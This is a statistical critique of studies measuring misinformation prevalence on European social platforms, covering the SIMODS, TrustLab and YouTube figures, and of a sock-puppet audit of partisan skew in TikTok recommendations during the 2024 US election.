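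Two of the other steps probably raise the measured share. According to Science Feedback, fact-checkers dropped an ambiguous or misinformation-related keyword if they found no viral misinformation in its first 20 search results. The GPT-4o-mini prompt published by Amarasinghe and colleagues told the model to keep posts that hint at a conspiracy, even if they contain no checkable claim, but to discard very short posts without a concrete claim. These rules are sensible for finding misinformation, but they also make it more common in the sample than in the wider public debate on the same topics, so Science Feedback goes too far when it calls its samples "representative" of what users see.

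### The results of both waves

The spring figures come from Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* and the October ones from its second report. The last two columns add posts that the fact-checkers labelled borderline or abusive:

| Platform | Mis/disinformation, spring | Mis/disinformation, October | With borderline and abusive, spring | With borderline and abusive, October |
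|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.2% | 25.0% | 34.1% | 43.2% |
| Facebook | 13.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 33.6% |
| YouTube | 8.5% | 12.3% | 22.4% | 27.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 10.6% | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| Instagram | 8.0% | 7.7% | 18.8% | 16.2% |
| LinkedIn | 2.3% | 1.0% | 7.5% | 4.1% |

In the spring, counting borderline and abusive posts along with mis/disinformation moves X from well below TikTok to almost level with it. In October, the TikTok sample had about 33 posts with mis/disinformation, 35 borderline posts and 8 abusive posts for every 100 that were credible or unverifiable. Most of the TikTok posts that Science Feedback calls "problematic" are therefore not misinformation by its own definition.

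Journalists can easily omit the qualifier "on the topics we investigated". Quinn, reporting on the second wave, described the 43.2% as a share of "all TikTok posts", but the calculation did not include videos on other topics, such as dance, football and recipes.

The platform figures also combine countries with very different shares. In Amarasinghe's analysis of the spring data, the TikTok share was 43% in France, 19% in Slovakia and 8% in both Poland and Spain. Only Slovakia's share was close to the overall 20%. Each country contributed the same number of posts, although Spain has about nine times as many people as Slovakia, so the overall figure isn't an estimate for the four populations combined.

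### Restricted and total prevalence

The published shares depend on which posts the researchers leave out. Amarasinghe and colleagues define two versions:

restricted prevalence = mis/disinformation / (mis/disinformation + credible + unverifiable)

total prevalence = mis/disinformation / all labelled posts

Science Feedback's main figures use restricted prevalence because experts advised comparing misinformation with other content on similar topics. In the spring data, restricted prevalence was 20.1% for TikTok and 6.8% for YouTube, while total prevalence was 11.2% and 3.8%. The restricted figures are almost twice as high because they exclude about 44% of the labelled posts on each platform, which were irrelevant, borderline, abusive or otherwise outside the three categories.

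"Total" is a slightly misleading name. The figure covers only posts that matched the keywords and that GPT-4o-mini kept, so 11.2% is not the share of everything on TikTok.

### How uncertain the spring figures are

Science Feedback's own intervals reflect the size of the sample and disagreement between fact-checkers. Amarasinghe and colleagues reanalysed the spring data and added the choice of keywords. These are their results for restricted prevalence, with 95% intervals:

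| Uncertainty included | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of posts | 20.1% [17.9–22.6] | 6.8% [5.4–8.4] |
| Annotator error | 20.8% [19.7–21.9] | 8.3% [7.5–9.2] |
| Choice of keywords and posts | 19.8% [12.6–25.5] | 6.8% [4.4–9.5] |
| All of these together | 20.7% [14.8–26.9] | 8.2% [5.7–11.0] |

For the sampling of posts, they used the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

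Here p is the share in the sample, n is the number of posts in the denominator and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The YouTube result corresponds to about 74 misinformation posts out of 1,095, for which the Wilson formula gives 5.4% to 8.4%. The textbook margin, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 5.3% to 8.2%. The difference matters more when the count is low. The fact-checkers found no misinformation in the Polish LinkedIn sample, so the textbook margin would be zero, which would wrongly rule out any such posts on the platform, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.1%.

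### Simulating the fact-checkers' mistakes

Four fifths of the posts have a label from only one fact-checker. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the other fifth to estimate how often a second opinion would have changed the first label. They sorted the labels into mis/disinformation, legitimate (credible or unverifiable) and everything else, and counted how often each first label ended up in each group. They then randomly relabelled the posts that had only one label, using those rates, and recalculated the share. They repeated this 500 times.

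Correcting for labelling errors in this way tends to raise the estimate. In an invented example, the first fact-checker labels 1,000 posts and finds misinformation in 80. A second check of some of these posts upholds 95% of the misinformation labels and changes 2% of the legitimate labels to misinformation. Applied to all 1,000 posts, these rates keep 76 of the 80 and add about 18 of the other 920, so the share rises from 8% to 9.4%. The correction adds more posts than it removes because so many more posts were labelled legitimate that even a small error rate among them has a larger effect.

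The correction raised the estimate of misinformation on YouTube from 6.8% to 8.3%. Science Feedback's method includes a similar correction, which explains why it had published 8.5% for the same period. The error rates used in the correction come from a random part of the same sample, so it avoids the usual weakness of classifier corrections, which is relying on error rates measured on different data.

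However, the intervals for annotator error are too narrow because the simulation treats the rates from the double-checked posts as exact, even though they come from small numbers. If the 2% in the example came from four changes among 200 posts, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%, and the corrected share anywhere from 8.3% to 12.2%. The problem is clearest in the published results for Facebook in Poland, where the estimate is 9.0% with an interval from 9.0% to 9.0%. The fact-checkers' disagreements in that small set happened not to change the result, so the interval showed no uncertainty.

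Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that annotator error mainly shifts the estimate and adds little to its uncertainty. Their conclusion about the shift is convincing, but they found little added uncertainty partly because they held the error rates fixed.

### Why the keywords matter so much

To measure the effect of the keywords, the researchers drew a new list of the same length at random from the old one, so some keywords appeared more than once and others not at all. With 100 keywords, each draw leaves out about 37. They collected the posts for the drawn keywords, took a random sample of them and calculated the share of misinformation. They did this for 500 keyword lists, with 500 samples of posts for each, and took the middle 95% of the results.

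Suppose there are only four keywords:

| Keyword | Posts | With misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| "Zelensky" | 25 | 1 |
| "migrants" | 25 | 1 |
| "vaccine side effects" | 25 | 4 |
| "climate scam" | 25 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

The share is 20%, with a Wilson interval of 13% to 29%. Posts found with the same keyword tend to be alike, so 25 of them give much less information than 25 posts chosen independently. If a draw of keywords includes "climate scam" twice and leaves out "Zelensky", the share is 33%, and if it does the reverse, the share is 7%. If misinformation were spread evenly, with five cases under each keyword, the choice of keywords would hardly matter.

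Accounting for the keywords makes TikTok's interval almost three times as wide. The roughly 1,100 TikTok posts in the calculation provide about as much information as 150 independent posts would. YouTube's interval widens less, from 3 points to about 5.

The joint estimate draws keywords, then posts, then simulated corrections to the labels. The researchers made 100 draws at each stage, for a million combinations. TikTok's joint interval is 12.1 points wide, slightly narrower than the 12.9 points for keywords and posts alone, even though it also accounts for labelling errors. One likely reason is that the joint analysis used only 100 keyword draws instead of 500, so a few extreme draws determine the ends of the interval, which are therefore approximate.

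Even so, the joint intervals for TikTok and YouTube don't overlap, so it is fairly safe to say that misinformation was more common in the TikTok sample. The comparison with Facebook is less certain. Facebook's joint interval, 12.0% to 16.0%, is much narrower than TikTok's only because the team had no record of which keyword had found each Facebook post, so the calculation leaves out keyword uncertainty. The same applies to Instagram.

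The missing records also affect the results by language. The researchers gave all posts without a recorded keyword the same "empty" keyword and resampled it like any other, so a single draw could leave out every post from Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. This probably partly explains why the interval for Slovak is so wide, at 4.5% to 16.7%, compared with 6.5% to 8.8% when it reflects only the sampling of posts.

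### What a fixed list cannot reveal

Resampling shows how much the result depends on individual keywords in the list, but not what the researchers would have found with other words. It can't account for new rumours, deliberate misspellings or coded phrases that the list doesn't cover, or for videos that mislead entirely through pictures and have no matching text.

The method also treats the list as a random selection from all the keywords the team might have used, but fact-checkers chose it by rules that favour misinformation. Suppose misinformation makes up 5% of posts found with neutral keywords and 35% of posts found with the other keywords. The estimated share would be 20% with a list that draws half its posts from each group, but 11% with a list that draws four fifths from neutral keywords. Both estimates could have narrow intervals, and neither interval would account for the effect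 of choosing a different list.

Weighting by views reduces this problem, because a keyword that finds only unpopular posts will contribute little to the sample. But a popular post that matches none of the keywords still can't be selected.

LinkedIn's results also call for caution because its posts were collected differently. LinkedIn gave Science Feedback random posts, so the misinformation-related keywords didn't determine which ones were included. Some of the gap between LinkedIn's 1% and TikTok's 25% may come from this difference. Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* cites LinkedIn's low share as part of the evidence that "product and policy choices matter". Those choices may well matter, and people are probably less likely to post misinformation where their employer can see it, but the comparison doesn't isolate either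 effect.

Amarasinghe and colleagues recommend using longer keyword lists, with several terms for each narrative, and recalculating the share with each keyword left out in turn. The code and labelled posts are public, but the researchers say platform restrictions prevent them from publishing which keyword each post came from, so outsiders can't do this recalculation, which is the most useful check.

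### Did misinformation rise in 2025?

Science Feedback reports significant increases on TikTok and YouTube between the two waves. Its October intervals are 22.6% to 27.5% for TikTok and 10.6% to 13.9% for YouTube. Whether the rise stands up depends on how much keyword uncertainty belongs in the comparison. These are approximate 95% intervals for the change, in percentage points:

| Uncertainty included | TikTok | YouTube |
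|---|---|---|
| Science Feedback's intervals in both waves | +4.8 [1.3 to 8.3] | +3.8 [1.5 to 6.1] |
| Joint interval in spring, Science Feedback's in October | +4.3 [−2.2 to 10.8] | +4.1 [1.0 to 7.2] |
| Joint interval in spring, equally wide one in October | +4.3 [−4.3 to 12.9] | +4.1 [0.4 to 7.9] |

TikTok's increase is no longer clear once keyword uncertainty is included. YouTube's is still clear, but only barely in the last row, and it would no longer be clear if keyword uncertainty grew in proportion to the share.

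The last two rows overstate the uncertainty in one respect, because they treat the keyword errors in the two waves as unrelated even though the team used the same keyword framework both times. If searches for "climate scam" return an unusual amount of misinformation in both waves, they raise both shares, and the effect largely cancels out of the difference. The right test would draw one list of keywords, apply it to both waves and record the change, then repeat this many times. The researchers have the data to do this for TikTok, YouTube and X, and the test would be worth running before anyone treats the rise as established.

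The team also changed how it collected videos, and this is harder to dismiss. In October it had access to research interfaces from TikTok and YouTube that it hadn't used in the spring. Its collection grew from 15,270 to 106,722 videos for TikTok and from 15,007 to 59,077 for YouTube. The spring YouTube collection covered everything published since January, while the October one went back only to July.

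Videos in the new TikTok sample were also less popular, averaging about 300,000 views each, compared with 970,000 in the spring. If misinformation is more common among moderately popular videos than among the biggest hits, this alone could raise its share of the sample. France's TikTok share fell slightly, to about 39%, but was by far the highest in both waves. Spain's roughly doubled, to 17%.

The two platforms where misinformation rose significantly are also the two whose collection method changed most. The team could check whether the new method caused the rise by recalculating the October shares without the videos from the new interfaces. The change in method cannot explain every increase, because Facebook's share including borderline and abusive posts rose by almost seven percentage points with the same method.

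Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* argues that the project is measuring "structural features of platforms, not short-term noise" because its two waves gave consistent results. The similar results show that the method is repeatable, but a keyword list that leads to overestimates of misinformation would do so in both waves.

### Searching for disinformation

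An earlier European pilot measured how easily people find misinformation when they look for it. Platforms that had signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation chose the company TrustLab to run it, according to the European Commission, and Meta, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn commissioned the work. The Code's report, *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation* (2023), covers 6,155 posts that TrustLab collected by searching six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain for popular disinformation keywords. TrustLab defined "discoverability" as the share of a platform's collected posts that contained mis/disinformation. It was highest on Twitter, at 42.8%, followed by Facebook at 31.3%, and lowest on YouTube, at 8.2%.

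TrustLab's figure for YouTube, 8.2%, is close to the 8.5% in the first SIMODS wave, but the similarity doesn't confirm either figure, because the studies sampled posts differently. TrustLab searched for disinformation keywords and gave each result equal weight, however many views it had. SIMODS also used neutral keywords and favoured popular posts. For Twitter, called X by the time of SIMODS, TrustLab's figure was 43% and SIMODS's was 11%.

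TrustLab's larger study, the Code of Practice on Disinformation's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence of Misinformation and Sources of Disinformation* (2024), covered 18,385 posts, adding France and leaving out X. TrustLab states that these posts are not a random sample of each platform. Science Feedback attributes the pilot's failure to measure prevalence to the limited scale of its data, but scale is only part of the reason. Ten times as many search results for "climate scam" would still not show how often ordinary users see such posts.

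### YouTube's own figure

Only YouTube can sample from all its views. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* introduced a quarterly estimate of the share of views that go to videos breaking its Community Guidelines. To make the estimate, the company samples views and sends the videos to reviewers, leaving out spam, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. The first published rate, for the last quarter of 2020, was 0.16% to 0.18% (YouTube, 2021). Three years earlier it was 0.63% to 0.72%, the NZ Herald reported.

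SIMODS's 12.3% for YouTube in October 2025 is about 70 times the 2020 rate, and its 27.0% with borderline and abusive content is about 160 times. Even if both measurements covered the same country and month, they could differ this much without contradiction. Take 10,000 invented views:

| Type of view | Number |
|---|---|
| All views | 10,000 |
| On SIMODS's topics, with a label that counts | 300 |
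| Of these, misinformation according to fact-checkers | 36 |
| Of these, misinformation that breaks YouTube's rules | 4 |
| Other videos that break the rules, such as nudity | 13 |

Misinformation makes up 12% of the views on these topics. If these topics account for 3% of all views, it makes up 0.36% of all views, while YouTube's violative view rate is 0.17%. Most of the gap between 12% and 0.17% arises because the first is a share of views on these topics and the second is a share of all views. The rest comes from YouTube's narrower definition of misinformation. The 3% is a guess, though Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar share of "News & Politics" videos among recommendations to new US accounts.

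Almost any content, even if it is widely viewed, looks small as a share of all views on a platform. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the 20 most widely viewed web domains together account for about 0.3% of views in Facebook's Feed.

The violative view rate also changes with YouTube's rules. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that stricter rules on online gambling caused a slight increase in the rate in early 2025. Looser rules can lower it. When YouTube stopped removing false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 US election, views of those videos no longer counted as violations on that ground.

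Google asked for an outside review of the sampling, which the consultancy Analysis Group published. Good sampling is this figure's main strength, and SIMODS lacks it. But the rate doesn't show how much false health advice people watch on YouTube, because it combines misinformation with nudity and violence and omits any false claim that the rules allow. Google also withheld the number of views behind the percentage, though 0.17% of YouTube's billions of daily views would be millions a day.

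### Objections and missing data

TikTok has dismissed several outside measurements as flawed. After a study by the campaign group Global Witness accused it of favouring some parties, TikTok told Brussels Signal that the study did not "accurately reflect how our recommendation system actually works" (*Flawed methods or right wing tilt*, 2025). Inquirer's *Media watchdog* reports a similar response to a study of TikTok's search results by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.

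Neither reply was about SIMODS, but both objections apply to it to some extent. SIMODS doesn't measure the recommender, so its results aren't evidence of what the recommender would show a particular user. It also starts from searches, and weighting by views only partly corrects for that. That objection would be stronger if platforms supplied data that made searches unnecessary.

Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act lets researchers who study risks to society ask the largest platforms for publicly available data. On 19 December 2024, Science Feedback asked all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language. Only LinkedIn supplied one. X refused in January 2025, saying the project did not meet the law's requirements, and had not answered an appeal by February 2026. TikTok granted access to its research interface on 31 March 2025, two weeks into the first wave and too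 late to use. YouTube granted access in time for the second wave. Both interfaces let researchers search by keyword or date but not draw a random sample.

Meta's research library covers only part of Facebook and Instagram, mostly accounts above a minimum number of followers, so a false claim that spreads through thousands of small personal accounts would be largely missing from it. TrustLab said it lacked internal platform data, and it bought its data from brokers, even though four of the companies it was measuring had commissioned the study.

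Science Feedback wants regulators to require random samples large enough for a margin of error of two or three percentage points. Platforms would have to document how they drew each sample and include posts that they or users later removed, so that auditors could repeat the draw. A margin of two or three points is adequate for estimating the share of misinformation within a topic, but too wide for estimating its share of all views, which might be 0.36%. At that rate, a random sample of 5,000 views would include about 18 views of misinformation, giving an estimated share between roughly 0.2% and 0.5%.

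The 200,000 posts per language that Science Feedback requested would allow both calculations if they came with view counts. If 3% of them were on the chosen topics, fact-checkers could draw their 500 from about 6,000 relevant posts, and would not be limited to posts that matched a keyword list.

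## When a difference in partisan labels shows a biased recommender

On a platform where 60 of every 100 political videos are Republican and viewers enjoy both sides' videos equally, a recommender that ignored party would show a new user about 60 Republican videos for every 40 Democratic ones. Some people would call that feed biased because the totals are unequal, while others would say the recommender had only passed on what people uploaded.

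Under the loosest definition, a recommender is biased if it shows more videos from one side than the other. To test this, an auditor only has to count each side's videos for a stated kind of account, such as new accounts with no history. A stricter definition is that the recommender treats comparable accounts unequally, for instance by giving Republicans' accounts more videos from their own side than it gives Democrats' accounts from theirs. Testing this requires accounts that differ only in party. Under the strictest definition, a recommender is biased if the mix of videos it shows differs from what supply or viewers' interest would predict. The auditor then needs an inventory of the available videos and a measure of interest that the recommender has not already influenced, and outsiders rarely have either.

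Platforms can run better tests themselves. Ibrahim and Girmay describe a 2022 study in which Huszár and colleagues compared Twitter users with a randomly chosen control group. They found that Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries studied, but found no significant link between an individual politician's party and amplification. Even a randomised experiment can therefore produce different results for parties and for individual politicians.

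### The TikTok audit of the 2024 election

In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues mainly tested for unequal treatment. They ran sock puppets in New York, Texas and Georgia for 27 weeks. They report that Republican-seeded accounts received about 11.5% more co-partisan content (videos aligned with the party whose content the account was trained on), while Democratic-seeded accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side.

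For the preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues set up 21 new accounts every week on 21 Android phones, with false GPS positions and network addresses to match the three states. To seed their recommendations, 18 accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from one party's channels, for a minute each. After a day's pause, they watched the For You page, at ten videos an hour and up to ten seconds per video. The other three accounts, all in Georgia, skipped the seeding. The researchers factory-reset the phones after each run.

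Of 567 runs, 323 met the team's standards: 136 Democratic, 135 Republican and 52 unseeded. TikTok had suspended some of the other accounts, and the phones in Texas had lost their internet connection for several weeks in the summer. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, and cut the longer record in each pair to the length of the shorter one. The remaining accounts received 284,093 recommendations of 176,252 unique videos.

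### Percentage points or relative differences

"11.5% more" could mean a rise from 40% to 51.5%, which is 11.5 percentage points, or from 40% to 44.6%, which is a relative increase of 11.5%. The preprint's detailed results settle the matter. These are the shares for the seeded accounts, counting a video as Republican-aligned if it supports Republicans or attacks Democrats, and the reverse for Democratic-aligned:

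| Accounts | Political share of labelled videos | Of these, own side | Opposing side | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Democratic | 26.5% | 37.0% | 16.4% | 46.7% |
| New York, Republican | 21.7% | 51.6% | 9.1% | 39.3% |
| Texas, Democratic | 28.1% | 34.2% | 18.4% | 47.3% |
| Texas, Republican | 24.9% | 57.4% | 7.7% | 34.9% |
| Georgia, Democratic | 32.0% | 39.7% | 17.3% | 43.0% |
| Georgia, Republican | 29.1% | 58.7% | 7.7% | 33.6% |

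In relative terms, Republican accounts received 39% to 68% more from their own side, and Democratic accounts received 80% to 139% more from the opposing side. The published figures are much smaller, so they must be differences in percentage points.

The headline gaps are still lower than those in the table, which are 15 to 23 points for own-side videos and 7 to 11 for opposing ones. This is probably because the table pools all recommendations, while the headline figures seem to average across runs or weeks. The preprint also gives a combined skew of 20.4 points (0.204), close to the sum of its two headline gaps.

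The preprint gives 11.8% and 7.5% in its abstract but 11.5% and 8.0% in its introduction, while the *Nature* abstract gives 11.5% and 7.5%. These differences are too small to matter, but the two versions differ more on the source of the skew. According to the *Nature* abstract, it is concentrated among high-reach Republican channels. In the preprint's regression, videos from the top channels were less likely than others to reach Democratic accounts as opposing content, and the team concluded that less popular channels contributed more to the skew.

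These shares are all percentages of political videos. In New York, own-side videos made up 11.2% of all labelled videos for Republican accounts and 9.8% for Democratic ones. The 15-point gap among political videos shrinks to 1.4 points among all labelled videos because the Democratic accounts received more political videos. In Texas and Georgia, the gap among all labelled videos is between four and five points.

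The unseeded accounts are the best test for unequal totals. Of the videos they were shown, 3.8% were political, and 24% of those were Republican-aligned and 7% Democratic-aligned. The 17-point difference shrinks to about five points when the shares are averaged by account and week instead of pooled. A new user in Georgia would probably have seen more Republican-aligned than Democratic-aligned videos, but few of either.

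The Democratic accounts received about twice as many Democratic-aligned videos as Republican-aligned ones, which contradicts the claim in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) that users tended to see more conservative than liberal content regardless of their initial political interests. Ibrahim's team distinguishes a "partisan-biased" algorithm, which moves everyone towards one party over time, from an asymmetrically polarising one, which shows one party's supporters more content from their own side. The team's results fit the second description better. The accounts also received more partisan feeds as the election approached, but each account lasted only a week, so this doesn't show that TikTok gradually made anyone's feed more extreme.

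### How the team labelled the videos

Ibrahim and colleagues downloaded English transcripts, which were available for 40,264 of the unique videos (22.8%) and for 26.2% of the recommendations. They then used a majority vote of GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and GPT-4 to label whether each transcript was political, whether it concerned the election or its main figures, and whether it was pro-Democratic, anti-Democratic, pro-Republican, anti-Republican or neutral. There was a majority on stance for 89.4% of the political videos, and the team left out the rest.

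The missing stance labels would not explain the whole gap even if 10.6% of each account's political videos had no majority label, and all of these were really own-side videos for Democrats and none were for Republicans. In New York, the Democratic accounts' own-side share would rise from 37.0% to 43.7%, and the Republican accounts' share would fall from 51.6% to 46.1%. The Republican accounts would also still be ahead in the other two states.

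To check the labels, three political science students read a sample of transcripts, with web searches allowed. The table compares the models' majority label with the students':

| Question | Agreement among the students (alpha) | Accuracy of the models' vote | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it political? | 0.89 | 96.5% | 0.97 |
| Is it about the election or its main figures? | 0.85 | 97.0% | 0.97 |
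| Which stance does it take? | 0.89 | 95.7% | 0.78 |

The F1 score for stance is surprisingly low given an accuracy of 95.7%. If it is an average over the five stances, the models labelled at least one of them poorly. The calculation may instead have included "no majority" as a sixth category, which would always score zero. If the other five averaged 0.94, the average over all six would be 0.78. The preprint doesn't break down the accuracy or the F1 score by stance or party, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

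It is also unclear how many videos this test covered. The preprint gives a sample of 500, but 96.5% of 500 is 482.5, so the reported accuracy must come from a different number of videos. This matters because the small groups, such as pro-Republican videos, may have contained only a few videos.

### How labelling errors could create a partisan gap

Suppose TikTok treats both groups identically. Each account's political videos are 40% own-side, 10% opposing and 50% neutral. The models recognise 90% of Republican-aligned videos but only 80% of Democratic-aligned ones, and label the rest neutral. The measured share is the true share multiplied by recall:

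| | True share | Measured for Republican accounts | Measured for Democratic accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own side | 40% | 40% × 0.90 = 36% | 40% × 0.80 = 32% |
| Opposing side | 10% | 10% × 0.80 = 8% | 10% × 0.90 = 9% |

The audit would report that Republican accounts get four points more content from their own side and Democratic accounts get one point more from the other side. Both gaps are in the same direction as in the real study, but here the labelling alone caused them. Running more accounts would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

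False positives can add to the effect. If the models also labelled a tenth of the neutral videos as Republican-aligned, the own-side gap would rise to nine points and the opposing gap to six, which is close to the published result.

The published accuracy makes an error this large unlikely. In that example, the models mislabel 11% of the Republican accounts' political videos and 14% of the Democratic accounts', compared with 4.3% in the students' test. A 4.3% error rate could still distort the result. If one in 100 political videos in each group's feeds is Democratic-aligned but labelled neutral, the measured share of own-side content falls by one point for the Democratic accounts, and the measured share of opposing content falls by one point for the Republican accounts. The combined skew rises by two points, or by four if those videos are labelled Republican-aligned instead.

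With a 4.3% error rate, labelling errors would add 8.6 points to the combined skew if they all marked Democratic-aligned videos as neutral. In the extreme and implausible case that they all marked Democratic videos as Republican, they would add 17 points, slightly less than the two headline gaps combined (about 19). But the error rate is uncertain. If the test covered about 200 videos, the true rate could be as high as 8%, and errors that all marked Democratic videos as neutral could then add 16 points. Labelling errors alone are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but they could account for several points of it.

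A confusion matrix for each party would be much better evidence. To detect a difference between recalls of 0.90 and 0.80 with reasonable confidence, the researchers would need about 200 human-labelled videos aligned with each party. The videos should come from both Republicans' and Democrats' feeds, because the models may miss a larger share of the Democratic videos that reach Republicans than of those that reach Democrats.

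### Democrats who criticise Democrats

Accuracy tests can't reveal problems in the categories. Ibrahim's team counts every anti-Democratic video as Republican-aligned. That includes a video in which a left-wing activist attacks Joe Biden over Gaza, and one in which a loyal Democrat says Biden is too old to run again. The students used the same categories, so they would have marked "anti-Democratic" as correct in both cases. Some of Lai's coders made a similar mistake when they labelled far-left attacks on Biden and Kamala Harris as conservative.

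This matters because most of the opposing content was negative. According to the team's article about the study, *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, Democratic accounts received anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts received anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time. This 8.4-point difference accounts for nearly all of the gap in opposing content.

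The topics suggest that some of these attacks came from the left. Of the 1,949 unique videos labelled anti-Democratic, 288 were about Biden's withdrawal from the race and 239 about Israel and Gaza, though a few may have covered both. Foreign policy and Gaza were also the topics on which Democratic accounts received more opposing videos than own-side ones. If a quarter of the anti-Democratic videos shown to Democratic accounts came from the left, moving them to the Democratic side would cut the opposing share by about 3.6 points and raise the own-side share by the same amount, removing more than a third of the combined skew. The quarter is a guess, and some anti-Republican videos probably come from conservatives. Checking who posted a few hundred of these videos could replace the guess with a count.

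### Which published checks help

Agreement among the three models says little about party-specific errors, which they could share, especially as two of them come from the same company.

The check on videos without transcripts is more useful. The students watched a random sample of 2,000 such videos from the Democratic accounts' feeds and 2,000 from the Republican accounts' feeds. Fewer of these videos were political, as expected, since videos without transcripts often show things like pets and landscapes. Among the political ones, the mix of Democratic-aligned, Republican-aligned and neutral videos did not differ significantly from the mix in the transcribed videos.

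The team presents this as evidence that the transcribed quarter of the feed represents the rest. It is also indirect evidence about the language models, because people labelled one set and models labelled the other. If the models had a strong slant, the two sets would probably look different. The strength of this evidence depends on how many political videos the students found. If 5% were political, each sample had only about 100, and a share of 40% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The researchers could also calculate the gap between Democratic and Republican accounts from the students' labels alone, without relying on the models.

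In the best published check against labelling errors, Ibrahim and colleagues used no stance labels and counted how often videos from well-known channels reached accounts of the opposite party. When TikTok recommended videos from Donald Trump's official channel to seeded accounts, 27% of those recommendations went to Democratic accounts. For Kamala Harris's channel, only 15% went to Republican accounts. Both channels' partisanship is known without a language model, so at least this part of the asymmetry isn't caused by labelling errors. But it doesn't show why TikTok recommended Trump's videos more widely. Trump may have interested more people outside his own party.

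### Were the accounts comparable?

An audit of unequal treatment also needs seed channels that differ only in party. The researchers compiled 54 partisan channels, paired Democratic and Republican ones by followers and likes, and used the ten closest pairs. Two Republican channels disappeared during the study, so they replaced both pairs. Each account watched eight channels chosen at random from its party's list.

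The matched channels were similar in size but differed in who ran them. The researchers list as a limitation that the Republican seeds were mostly independent creators, while the Democratic seeds were more often officeholders, such as Bernie Sanders and several other members of Congress. Eleven of the 12 Democratic channels had TikTok's verification badge, compared with two of the 12 Republican ones.

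TikTok's recommender may have learned different things from the two sets of seed videos. Common hashtags in the Republican set included "trump2024", "conservative" and "backtheblue". Those in the Democratic set included "therentistoodamnhigh", "emmys" and "appletv", partly because one of the channels belonged to Jon Stewart's television show. A recommender could reasonably infer that the first kind of viewer wants Republican videos and the second is interested in housing, talk shows and politics in general. It would then send the Democratic accounts fewer partisan videos without favouring either party.

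Some evidence counts against this explanation. The Democratic accounts received a larger share of political videos than the Republican accounts in all three states, so TikTok had certainly detected their interest in politics. They had also watched more seed videos, averaging 341 to 377, compared with 312 to 317 for the Republican accounts. If more seeding produces a more partisan feed, this difference should have narrowed the gap. But neither point shows that TikTok identified the party of both groups equally well.

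Because the channels were chosen at random, the researchers can test whether the type of channel causes the gap by checking whether accounts seeded with more officeholders received fewer own-side videos than accounts seeded with more independent creators. A new audit could seed one set of accounts with politicians from both parties and another with influencers from both. If the gap appeared in both sets, the type of channel would not be the cause.

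TikTok correctly objects that the study's accounts do not behave like real users. After the first day, they watched every recommended video for up to ten seconds, whichever side it was on. A real Democrat would probably skip many attacks on Democrats, and TikTok would then presumably show fewer of them. The 7.5 points may therefore overstate what an established Democratic user sees. The researchers agree that their accounts capture only the earliest stage of a user's time on TikTok.

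However, the Republican accounts behaved in the same artificial way, so TikTok's objection does not explain why the two groups got different results. It could do so only if the same behaviour sent a different signal for each party's videos. For example, if Republican-aligned videos were much shorter, TikTok might treat ten seconds of viewing as a sign of greater interest in them, because ten seconds is a larger part of a short video. In the preprint's data, they were only slightly shorter.

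The team also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users about how their feeds had changed since March 2024. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were seeing more political content from their own side. This is weak support for the audit because people were describing a period in which their party had won or lost an election. When asked an open question about the feed as a whole, Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly in how often they mentioned such a shift.

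### What engagement would have predicted

To test whether recommendations departed from viewers' interest, Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 simple models of a recommender that ignores party. Each model randomly sampled the videos the accounts had seen up to a given week, giving more weight to videos with more likes, plays, shares, comments or followers. Some versions also favoured recent videos. The models predicted skews between −0.08 (favouring Democrats) and +0.04 (favouring Republicans), while the observed skew was +0.20.

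The observed and predicted figures may not be on the same scale, because the observed skew looks like the sum of two gaps, while the predictions seem to be for one mixed feed. Averaged over both groups of accounts, the observed skew would be about +0.10, which is still more than twice the highest prediction, so the conclusion holds.

Labelling errors also affect the models less than they affect the headline gap. Both use the same labelled videos, so if the language models labelled too many videos Republican-aligned, the predicted skew would rise along with the observed skew, and part of the error would cancel out when the two are compared.

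The models are less convincing as a picture of supply. They draw only on videos that TikTok had already recommended to the team's accounts, not on all uploaded videos. Like and play counts also depend partly on earlier recommendations. The researchers tried to correct for this by dividing likes and comments by an estimate of how often TikTok had recommended the video. None of the models reproduces personalisation, since each gives a video the same chance of reaching a Democrat as a Republican.

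A personalised recommender could create the gap without favouring a party if Democrats watched Republican videos more readily than Republicans watched Democratic ones. The team looked for signs of this in the comments. Republican-aligned comments made up 13.4% of those under Democratic-aligned videos, while Democratic-aligned comments made up 10.3% of those under Republican-aligned videos, so Democrats did not seem more willing to watch the other side. After the team adjusted for such comments and for engagement, the odds that a partisan video came from the opposing side were still 2.8 times as high for Democratic accounts as for Republican ones. But comments are an incomplete measure of viewing, because most viewers never comment and people can watch a video that infuriates them to the end without reacting publicly.

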